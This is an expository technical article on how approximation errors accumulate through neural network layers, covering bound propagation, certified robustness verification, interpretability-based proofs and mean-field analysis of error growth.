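# How approximation errors add up across the layers of a neural network

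## What a layer-by-layer analysis is and how its error is counted

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in a series of simple steps, called layers. A layer-by-layer analysis is a way to work out how the network behaves without running it on every possible input. The analyst starts with a simplified description of the inputs, calculates what the first layer does to that description, simplifies the result, passes it to the second layer, and so on to the output. Researchers use such methods to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the output much, to estimate how often a network will fail, and to describe in human terms what a language model computes.

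Each simplification introduces an error, so the next layer starts from a description that is already somewhat wrong. Large networks have dozens of layers, so how useful the approach is depends on how these errors change from layer to layer.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The simplest networks in this literature are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Each entry of the layer's output corresponds to a neuron and is called that neuron's activation. The vector of all these entries is also called the layer's activation. The width, n, is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth, L, is the number of layers. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones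 with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which process text as a sequence of short pieces known as tokens. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write one layer as two additions:

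h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP block processes each position separately. In the MLP block, one matrix maps the vector, usually into a much wider space, a nonlinear function such as ReLU is applied, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original width. Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. An error in one block's output therefore becomes part of the input to every later block.

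### Why an exact analysis is out of reach

Nonlinear functions make exact analysis hard. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to one affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) therefore treats a network as a finite list of affine functions. The list can be very long, since four layers of 256 neurons allow up to 2^1024 patterns, a number with 309 digits.

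Many of those patterns never occur, but counting those that do is intractable. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this counting problem is NP-hard and #P-hard even with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). On the hardest cases, the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Yes-or-no questions are no easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether the output stays below a threshold for every input in a region is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Without the nonlinear functions, such questions become linear programs, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), and computers solve those routinely.

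Averages are also hard to compute exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) describes the exact calculation of a network's expected loss as "typically intractable". The usual substitute is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. Its mean squared error falls in proportion to the number of runs, so each additional correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many runs. Sampling also gives no guarantee about inputs that were not sampled.

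### What four techniques keep and discard

Bound propagation computes a region guaranteed to contain every activation the allowed inputs can produce. In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each neuron. The region doesn't show how often each activation occurs, and the interval version also doesn't show which activations occur together.

Moment propagation computes the mean and variance of a layer's activations, and sometimes their covariance, from the same statistics for the previous layer. It discards all other information about the distribution unless the analyst also tracks higher cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian (a bell curve) and so measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

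Assumed density filtering replaces the true distribution after each step with the closest member of a simple family, usually a Gaussian. It keeps that member's few parameters and discards all other information about the true distribution.

Sparse replacement works on individual inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector from a few active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transcoder extends this idea from the activations to the computation of a sublayer. Sparse replacement keeps a short list of features that a person may be able to label and discards the part of the vector that those features fail to rebuild.

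The meaning of "error" therefore depends on the method. In bound propagation, it is slack, the amount by which the computed region exceeds the true one. In moment propagation, it is the difference between an estimated statistic and its true value. In assumed density filtering, it is the mismatch between two distributions, and in sparse replacement, it is the difference between two activation vectors on the same input.

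### One-step error and chained error

The one-step error of a layer is the error its approximation makes when given the true input to that layer. The chained error is the error at a layer when every earlier layer is approximated too. Numerical analysts make the same distinction when they solve differential equations in small steps, and call the two errors local and global truncation error.

The error from one layer's approximation can differ greatly from the error accumulated over all the layers. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, an AI-assisted entry to a contest run by the Alignment Research Center, propagated means and covariances through random ReLU networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The last layer's approximation had a mean squared error of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ when its input was the true statistics, and 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, or 52 times as much, when its input came from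 the approximations of the earlier layers.

Transcoders can be tested with or without accumulated error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes two ways to replace all the MLP blocks of a model at once. In the clean-input protocol, every replacement receives the residual stream that the original model computed, so each one makes only its one-step error. In the error-propagating protocol, it receives the stream with all earlier errors included. A perfect set of replacements would score about the same on both, but an imperfect set may still do well on the clean-input test. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces the MLP blocks of an image generator, tests the whole chain because small errors per block can compound into a substantial drift in the picture. *Accelerating Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Classification and Detection* (2015) had already warned that errors from shallow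 layers accumulate rapidly when engineers approximate each layer independently.

### The error recursion

Write F for a true layer, F̂ for its approximation, h for the true input and ĥ for the approximate input that the chain delivers. The chained error after the layer is F̂(ĥ) − F(h). Adding and subtracting F̂(h) splits it in two:

F̂(ĥ) − F(h) = [F̂(ĥ) − F̂(h)] + [F̂(h) − F(h)]

The right-hand bracket is the one-step error, of size d. The left-hand bracket is the inherited error after its passage through the layer. If the inherited error had size e on arrival, it now has size g·e, where g is the gain, the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks it. When the two brackets point the same way, their sizes add:

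e(next) = g·e + d

When they point in different directions, the sum is smaller, so the formula is an upper limit. *LoopQ* (2026) splits the error differently, by adding and subtracting F(ĥ) instead. This makes g a property of the exact layer and d the fresh error on the approximate input.

Suppose every layer multiplies the error it receives by g and adds a fresh error of size d, and the first layer receives an exact input. After L layers the total error is d·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)), which equals d·(1 − g^L)/(1 − g) unless g is 1. If the fresh errors have random signs, their squares add instead of their sizes, and the typical total is the square root of d²·(1 + g² + g⁴ + …), again with L terms.

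| Gain | Aligned, 10 layers | Aligned, 100 layers | Random signs, 10 layers | Random signs, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5d | 10d | 2.2d | 2.3d |
| 1 | 10d | 100d | 3.2d | 10d |
| 1.1 | 16d | 138,000d | 5.2d | 30,000d |

With a gain of 0.9, the total error approaches 10d as the network gets deeper. Errors from early layers shrink as they pass through later ones, so in a deep network about 65% of the total comes from the last ten layers.

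When the gain is 1, later layers neither shrink nor amplify an error, so the total depends mostly on the signs of the errors. If each of L layers adds an error of size d, the total is L·d when the signs all match and about √L·d when they are random. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) analyzes this case for the residual stream, treating each layer's error as added directly to the stream. The variances of the errors sum, while a structured bias keeps accumulating as the model gets deeper.

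With a gain of 1.1, the total error is about 16d after 10 layers and about 138,000d after 100. Errors made in the first ten layers account for more than 60% of the 100-layer total. Random signs reduce that total by a factor of less than five. Over 100 layers, a ten percent difference in the gain therefore changes the total far more than a tenfold improvement in the one-step error.

### What the single number leaves out

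An error in a network is a vector, and a layer can stretch it in one direction while shrinking it in another. To account for this, *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions* (2020) multiplies the error from earlier layers by the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its slopes at the given input, and adds a remainder for curvature. In a ReLU neuron, for example, a small input error passes through unchanged if the input is positive but disappears if the input is well below zero.

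The gain also changes from layer to layer. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) disturbed the input of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, and tracked the relative error through its layers. The error shrank in 21 of 23 steps between layers, but the final layer roughly doubled the squared error.

Even so, a recursion with a separate gain for each layer can describe a real model well. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized Qwen3 language models, storing each weight in only three bits, and measured the gain and the fresh error at each layer. A recursion of the form above, in squared relative error, closely reproduced the error they observed. It omitted an interaction term, which accounts for how differently a quantized layer responds to a disturbed input than to a clean one, but this made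 it only slightly less accurate.

That will not hold everywhere, because fresh errors may depend on those already made. The errors in Henry's networks were not nearly independent, although their total size made them look so. The squared chained error was 52 times the last squared one-step error. With a gain of 1 and equal one-step errors at all 32 layers, that factor would be 32 if the errors had random signs and 1,024 if they were fully aligned. When Henry replaced the chain's covariances with the true ones at every layer, the final error rose from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, because the errors in the covariances had been offsetting errors in the means.

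### Three measures of error

Absolute error is the size of the difference between the approximate activation and the true one. Relative error is the absolute error divided by the size of the activation, or by its variance. A third measure is the change in the model's output. For language models, this is usually the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two probability distributions are the same.

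Absolute error can grow in a layer while relative error shrinks, so whether errors "grow" depends on which one a paper reports. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Basu and colleagues found that the squared size of the residual stream grew about 123-fold while the squared relative error fell to about a quarter. This implies that the squared absolute error grew about 31-fold. Taking square roots gives gains of roughly 5.5 for absolute error and 0.5 for relative error.

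Relative error and output change can also rank replacements differently. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders in the language model Gemma 3 4B with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons of each MLP block and applies a trained linear correction. The simpler replacement left considerably more of the variance unexplained, yet it changed the model's predictions less. Evidently, part of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the model's predictions.

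Squared error and error size are also easy to confuse. A layer that multiplies the squared error by 1.21 multiplies the error's size by 1.1. If each layer adds the same amount to the squared error, the error's size grows as √L over L layers.

### Worst-case guarantees and average-case estimates

A worst-case guarantee bounds the error on every allowed input, while an average-case estimate has a small expected error but may be much less accurate in single cases. Wu and colleagues, for instance, average the squared error of their method over random draws of the network's weights, so their accuracy theorems apply to random networks on average and don't guarantee the error for any particular network.

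A guarantee and an average-case estimate use different numbers in the recursion. A guarantee has to use the largest gain that could apply to any error, and it has to assume that fresh errors align unless there is proof that they don't. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) gives a bound of this kind, in which an error ε at the first layer may become λ^K·ε after K layers, where λ reflects how strongly a layer can stretch a vector. An average-case estimate uses the gains that typically apply. Basu and colleagues report largest possible gains of about 300 to 13,000 for individual sublayers, but the relative error they tracked through GPT-2 Small shrank at every step between layers. The comparison is rough because the large figures concern absolute error, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

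Some researchers would give up the guarantee for this reason. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried to turn explanations of very small transformers into short proofs of their accuracy. It identified a key obstacle in the compounding of "structureless" errors, which are leftovers with no pattern that a proof could use, and suggested that typical-case estimates might avoid the problem.

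People hold roughly three views about approximation errors in deep networks. Some think errors grow with depth, because layers enlarge the errors they receive and add new ones. Others think errors level off, because layers damp old errors about as fast as new ones arrive. A third group thinks an analyst can deal with the errors, either by correcting for them during the layer-by-layer calculation or by carrying more statistics from each layer to the next, which takes more computation.

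## The view that errors grow: guaranteed bounds

The best evidence that errors grow with depth comes from bound propagation, which people use to prove that something holds for every allowed input. For instance, they can prove that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels never alters the label an image classifier assigns. The method computes a region that contains every output the network can produce for those inputs, and the proof succeeds if the correct label has the highest score everywhere in that region. A region that is too large never leads to a false proof, but it may include outputs that the network can't produce and in which a wrong label scores highest. The check then fails even if the network is safe. Overestimates that grow from layer to layer therefore limit how deep a network can be before the proofs stop working.

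### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, set out its two steps. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, and the inputs x lie between l and u. Split W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Then:

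lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The split is necessary because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest product. The second step applies ReLU to both limits, which is valid because ReLU never decreases as its input rises.

If a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and both inputs are between −1 and 1, then z is between −2 − 3 + 1 = −4 and 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. After ReLU, the limits are 0 and 6. The interval before ReLU has a half-width of 5, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In general, an affine layer with weight matrix W multiplies the vector of input half-widths by |W|, the matrix of the absolute values of W's entries.

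Both limits are exact for this neuron, since some allowed input reaches each of them. Slack appears when a later layer combines several neurons, because the intervals don't record which values occur together. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Let x, y and z lie between −1 and 1, and let A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z. The exact intervals are [−2, 4] for A and [−3, 5] for B, so interval arithmetic puts A + B in [−5, 9]. But x and y cancel, so A + B = 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. The computed interval is seven times as wide as the exact one, even though the intervals for A and B were both exact.

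### The wrapping effect

Mathematicians who study differential equations call the repeated form of this loss the wrapping effect. An example is a network with two neurons per layer and no ReLU, in which every layer rotates its input by 45 degrees. The inputs fill a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one layer, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, with its corners √2 from the center. IBP can only represent upright boxes, so it encloses the tilted square in a box with half-width √2. The second layer rotates this larger box, including the corners that no input can reach, and the next upright box has half-width 2.

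Each layer multiplies the half-width by √2, so after ten layers it is 32. The true set hasn't grown. Ten turns of 45 degrees add up to one and a quarter full turns, which puts the square back where it started.

In wider layers the factor is much larger. Krukowski and colleagues prove this for random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and leave all distances unchanged. At width n, each such layer multiplies the half-width of the IBP box by about √(2n/π), whereas the smallest box around the true outputs has a half-width of about √(2n/π) at any depth. The factor arises because IBP adds up the absolute values of each neuron's weights. The squares of these weights sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to about √(2n/π).

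At a width of 256, the factor is 12.8 per layer. After ten layers, the IBP box has a half-width of about 10¹¹, while the smallest correct box has one of about 13. At a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, the factor is 51. The theorem covers only random layers without nonlinear functions, but it shows that the growth doesn't depend on nonlinearity or on any sensitivity of the network.

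Krukowski and colleagues also describe solvers for differential equations. Smaller time steps usually make a numerical solution more accurate, but when the solver uses intervals, they make the overestimate larger because the solver has to wrap the set in a box more often.

### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this loss by propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means IBP loses nothing, and 0.01 means its box is 100 times as wide as the smallest box.

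For a network made only of linear layers, both widths have simple formulas. If every input can vary by ε, the half-widths are:

smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

IBP box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

An input usually influences an output along many paths, some positive and some negative. The first formula lets these paths cancel before it takes absolute values, while the second takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents any cancellation.

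For two layers with random Gaussian weights and n neurons between them, Mao and colleagues show that tightness is close to √(π/(2n)), which is 0.056 for 500 neurons. This formula is the inverse of the growth factor in the theorem on orthogonal layers, so two different random models give the same loss of tightness. For L layers, tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). Ten layers of 500 neurons therefore have a tightness of at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the IBP box is at least 1.8 million times too wide.

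Tightness thus falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Smaller weights don't help, since they shrink both boxes by the same factor. Mao and colleagues measured the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks. Adversarial training, a common defense that trains a network on deliberately misleading images, didn't remove the problem. A four-layer image classifier trained this way had a tightness of 0.001.

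### Linear relaxations and back-substitution

Better methods track how neurons vary together. A linear relaxation bounds each neuron from below and above by affine functions of the network's input instead of by two numbers. Affine layers turn such functions into affine functions without loss. A ReLU neuron also causes no loss if it is on for all allowed inputs or off for all of them.

Only unstable neurons, whose input z can be negative or positive, need an approximation. If z ranges from l to u, the upper bound is the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower bound is a line αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, which is 0.75 above the true value at z = 0.

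Back-substitution combines these lines across layers. To bound a neuron in layer 10, the algorithm writes it as a function of the neurons in layer 9. It replaces each of those with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and repeats this until only the network's input is left. It then computes a numerical bound. In the network of 45-degree turns, this multiplies all ten turns together before any signs are lost, so it gives the exact square instead of a box 32 times too wide.

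DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used algorithms of this kind, choose the slopes α by fixed rules. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient descent to make the final bound as tight as possible, repeating the whole back-substitution at each adjustment. Even one round takes a lot of computation in a deep network, because every layer needs its own pass back to the input. A 10-layer network requires 55 layer steps and a 100-layer network requires 5,050, whereas IBP requires 10 and 100.

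The remaining slack comes from the unstable neurons, and slack from earlier layers increases it. The upper line exceeds the ReLU by as much as −lu/(u − l). If earlier slack doubles the computed range from [−1, 3] to [−2, 6], this gap also doubles, from 0.75 to 1.5. Wider ranges also make more neurons unstable. The fresh error d in the error recursion is therefore not constant. If d is c times the inherited error e, the next error is (g + c)·e, which has the same effect as raising the gain from g to g + c. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) list this feedback as one reason such bounds are loose, and warn that it can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

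### The convex relaxation barrier

CROWN, DeepPoly and many similar algorithms replace each nonlinear function separately with a convex region that contains its graph. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle. Salman and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much better these methods could become. They proved that no method in this family can beat a linear program that uses the triangle at every neuron, and then solved this program exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

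The best possible relaxation was only slightly better than the fast methods. One test used an adversarially trained handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An exact solver, limited to one hour per problem, showed that an attacker could cause errors on between 16% and 34% of the images. A fast relaxation could only guarantee a figure below 71%, and the best possible relaxation a figure below 62%. On most of the digit networks, the largest change that the relaxations could prove harmless was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change that an attack found.

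The barrier applies only to methods that relax each nonlinear function by itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats a ReLU and the weighted sum that feeds it as one function, and its fast algorithm proved more than any method limited by the barrier could. Branch-and-bound also avoids the barrier. It splits an unstable neuron into two cases, on and off, and bounds each case separately, so the neuron is exact in both. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) use it to check their networks in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. With enough splits, the answer for the whole network is exact too, but k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases.

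### Transformers

Attention is harder to bound than an MLP block because it multiplies activations together. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers, which bounds a product xy from below by a plane. If l₁ and l₂ are the lower bounds of x and y, the gap between the product and the plane is (x − l₁)(y − l₂). The largest possible gap is the range of x times the range of y. Doubling both ranges quadruples this maximum, whereas doubling the input range of a ReLU only doubles its largest gap.

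Shi and colleagues trained small transformers with one, two and three layers to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They computed the largest radius within which the vector representing one word can move while the classification provably stays the same. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the classification, and its distance from the original word gives an upper limit on the radius. The table shows averages over ten reviews and all word positions.

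| Layers | Upper limit | Proved with IBP | Proved with linear bounds | Linear bounds as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.103 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 14% |
| 3 | 1.090 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 7% |

The upper limit and accuracy hardly changed with depth, but the radius that IBP could prove shrank about 1,400-fold with the second layer and another 310-fold with the third. The radius from the linear bounds fell by about two thirds and then by half. On a second set of reviews, it fell more slowly as a share of the upper limit, from 69% with one layer to 50% with two and 29% with three. Some of the decline may be real, since a deeper model could be more sensitive to points between words, which the vocabulary search doesn't test, but that would hardly account for the 400,000-fold drop under IBP.

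Full back-substitution was also slow, because every position in a text depends on every other. On reduced models it took about 140 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for only carrying linear bounds forward. Combining the two methods took 26 seconds and gave almost the same radius as full back-substitution. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a well-known language model of the time, because they considered it too difficult to verify tightly.

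Methods have since improved. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) proved radii that were on average 28 times larger than the previous best. It used zonotopes, which are boxes sheared in many directions, so that their shape records which neurons vary together. But zonotopes still work poorly in deep networks when an algorithm passes them through one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried this on a four-layer toy transformer whose vectors had only eight entries, and its proofs failed in every test that involved more than one layer.

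To fix this, that paper approximated all the earlier layers together with a single linear map around the given input, instead of working layer by layer. This produced proofs at every depth where the first method had failed, in a twenty-third of the time. However, the method estimates the linear map's error from 30 sampled points, so the result is weaker than a strict guarantee.

According to Le and colleagues, the best verifiers in 2026 handle networks with millions of parameters. GPT-2 Small, which is tiny for a language model, has 124 million. A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) still describes the products in attention as an extreme difficulty.

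### Proofs from an explanation of the model

Understanding how a network works might make a tight proof possible with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this on the simple task of naming the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP block, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. They then worked out the mechanism, in which the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

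Next they wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that reads a model's weights and returns an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. When a strategy leaves part of the model unexplained, the guarantee must hold even if that part behaves in the worst possible way.

Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the true accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that divides the model into separate paths takes only 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that builds in most of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees at least 70.2%. Some of the shortest proofs guarantee practically nothing. For proofs of a given length, the bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

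Much of the loss in the shortest proofs comes from multiplying errors. The model computes its attention scores from a product of four matrices. The researchers split each matrix into a simple part they understood and a remainder that looked like noise. In one model, they multiplied the four remainders and found that the resulting scores for a given query differed by at most 1.85, which is small.

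That multiplication takes too much computation for a short proof, which has to bound the product from the separate matrices instead. The four remainders can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. The product of these factors is about 30, and two scores can differ by up to √2 times that, so the difference is at most about 43. A calculation that takes less compute gives a limit of 97, and the one that takes the least gives 2,732, almost 1,500 times the true value. Switching from a method that multiplies some of the matrices to the one that gives 97 lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 60% to 28% on average.

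This is the error recursion with worst-case gains, and it loosened the bound within a single attention head. The noise doesn't actually build up, because the product of the remainders is small, but the researchers found no explanation for this that was shorter than doing the multiplication. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why errors stay small, in which case understanding the mechanism better wouldn't tighten the proof. One toy task can't settle that, but the same difficulty would arise at every layer of a deeper model.

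### Networks trained to have tight bounds

The main reply to all this evidence is that the networks were not trained to suit the bounding methods. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the worst-case loss at every step and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The resulting network has weights for which the bounds are close to the true worst-case loss.

Mao and colleagues showed that, with two linear layers, the IBP box is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If the combined matrix is 100 by 100, this leaves only 199 of its 10,000 signs to be chosen freely. A network that meets the condition, even approximately, can represent far fewer functions.

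Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show the downside of this. All the networks in the table have the same four-layer architecture. "Proved" is the share of test images for which a verifier showed that the network gives the right label under every allowed change. The largest allowed change per pixel is 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Tightness (2 levels) | Accuracy | Proved | Tightness (8 levels) | Accuracy | Proved |
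|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no bounds | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Full IBP training shrank the box from 1,000 times too wide to about 1.25 times too wide. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 18 percentage points for the smaller changes and 27 points for the larger ones. SABR, which trains on the IBP bounds of a small part of the allowed region, lowered accuracy less.

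Training for the tightest possible bounds doesn't always give the highest proved accuracy. IBP-R, the method of De Palma and colleagues, uses IBP only as a mild penalty and relies on branch-and-bound for the final proof. It had the highest proved accuracy in the table for the smaller changes, although its IBP box was 30 times too wide. The tighter networks did better for the larger changes.

Other training methods also produce networks with tight bounds. When Salman and colleagues tested a digit network trained with a linear relaxation, an attacker could cause errors on 14.5% of the images, and the fast method guaranteed that the error rate could not exceed 18.3%. For the adversarially trained network of the same size, the guaranteed limit was 71%. Le and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from radio signals while penalizing the product of the largest gains of all layers,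 and the product fell from 216 to 25. In tests with real radios, the largest observed error was 0.082, and the guaranteed limit was 0.128.

A network's design can have a similar effect. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds networks from parts with restricted weights. With eight layers, the computed region stayed 1.2 to 1.4 times the size of the input change as that change grew a hundredfold, while the same ratio grew twelvefold for zonotopes on ordinary networks. For recurrent networks, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) predicted that IBP's provable radius would collapse over long distances in some architectures but not in others.

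The growth factor therefore depends on both the network and the method. IBP can be almost exact on one four-layer classifier and useless on another with the same architecture. But this reply only helps someone who controls the training. Anyone verifying a finished language model has to work with weights trained for a different purpose.

Depth has drawbacks even with certified training. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and measured the share of training images for which IBP could prove the right label. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though extra layers should have made the training data easier to fit. Beyond seven layers tightness rose again, which suggests that keeping the box small took away more of the deeper networks' flexibility.

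## The view that errors level off: damping and robustness

An approximation's actual errors may accumulate much less than a guaranteed bound suggests. If every layer removes a fixed share of the error it inherits, the total levels off, as in the error recursion with a gain of 0.9. The classic proof that errors from repeated approximation can level off this way comes from outside neural networks.

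### A theorem about approximate filtering

In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) studied how a computer can track a system that changes at random, such as freeway traffic, from noisy sensor readings. The exact method updates a probability for every possible state. With many variables there are too many states for this, so the computer replaces the distribution with a simpler one after each step, as in assumed density filtering.

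Their theorem depends on the mixing rate, γ. Each state the system could be in now gives a set of probabilities for its state one step later. The overlap between two of these sets is found by taking the smaller probability for each outcome and adding them up, and γ is the smallest overlap for any pair of current states. Suppose a switch flips with probability 0.1 at each step. If it is on now, it will next be on with probability 0.9 and off with probability 0.1. If it is off now, these numbers are reversed. The smaller probability is 0.1 for each outcome, so γ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

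By the theorem, one step of the process multiplies the KL divergence between the true and the approximate distribution by at most 1 − γ. The proof splits each step into two parts. In the first, the system moves with probability γ to a shared state, from which its future no longer depends on where it started, and otherwise stays where it is. Both distributions then put probability γ on the shared state, so the divergence is exactly 1 − γ times what it was. The second part completes the step at random, which cannot increase the KL divergence.

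If each simplification adds at most ε to the divergence from the truth, the divergence follows the error recursion with a gain of at most 1 − γ, so the total never exceeds ε/γ. For the switch, this limit is 5ε, however long the process runs. Sensor readings don't increase the divergence on average, so the bound still holds with them, but only for the average. An unlikely run of readings can leave a large error for a while.

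The theorem's assumptions fit neural networks badly. A layer with fixed weights deterministically sends each activation vector to a single output, and two different outputs don't overlap, so γ is zero. That leaves only the fact that no layer increases a KL divergence, so the total can still grow by ε per layer.

Even in random systems, the mixing rate γ can shrink exponentially with size. Boyen and Koller show that for N independent switches that each flip with probability δ, γ is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With 100 switches and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 10⁻²⁰. They get a useful rate for systems made of loosely connected parts, provided that the approximation treats the parts as independent. If each part has a mixing rate of at least γ, depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, the whole system's rate is at least (γ/r)^q. In a fully connected layer of 256 neurons, r and q would both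 be 256, so this guarantee is worthless too.

### Ordered, critical and chaotic networks

Mean-field theory applies a similar idea to very wide networks with random weights. Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used it to study how the distance between two inputs changes from layer to layer. Suppose the weights have variance σ²/n and the nonlinear function is φ. In deep layers, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby activation vectors by

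χ = σ² · E[φ′(z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, and E is the average over the Gaussian distribution that a neuron's input z settles into. The gain for a small error is √χ.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime, where differences shrink exponentially and errors level off as they do in the filtering theorem. If χ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and small errors grow exponentially. With a bounded activation function such as tanh, they eventually stop growing, but by then the approximate activation is about as far from the true one as an unrelated input's activation would be. At χ = 1, the critical point, small errors neither grow nor shrink exponentially.

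The drawback of the ordered regime is that it shrinks differences between inputs as well as errors. With a gain of 0.9, a hundred layers reduce both to 0.003% of their original size, so the output hardly depends on the input. According to *Chaos in reason*, a review of this work by Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), training succeeds only near the border between order and chaos. Residual connections make the transition more gradual, so that differences grow or shrink polynomially with depth instead of exponentially.

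The regimes also depend on whether one measures absolute or relative error. In a ReLU network without bias terms, χ is σ²/2, and the squared size of the activations changes by the same factor at each layer. Smaller weights therefore shrink the absolute error but don't change the relative error.

### Normalization and the growing residual stream

Transformers can shrink the relative error even when the absolute error persists. Most of them normalize the residual stream before each block, rescaling the vector to a standard size. The stream also grows with depth. Suppose it has size 10 and contains an error of size 1. If later blocks bring the stream to size 100 without removing the error, the relative error falls from 10% to 1%. After normalization, the error passed to subsequent blocks is then a tenth as large as before. The final prediction is also computed from a normalized stream, so relative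 error matters more for predictions than absolute error.

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, works out what this does to the total. If all blocks add outputs of similar size in unrelated directions, the stream has a size of about √l after l layers. An error that makes up a share ε of block l's output is then only ε/√l of the stream. If later layers neither enlarge nor shrink relative errors, and the errors have random signs, the squared total is about

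ε² · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L)

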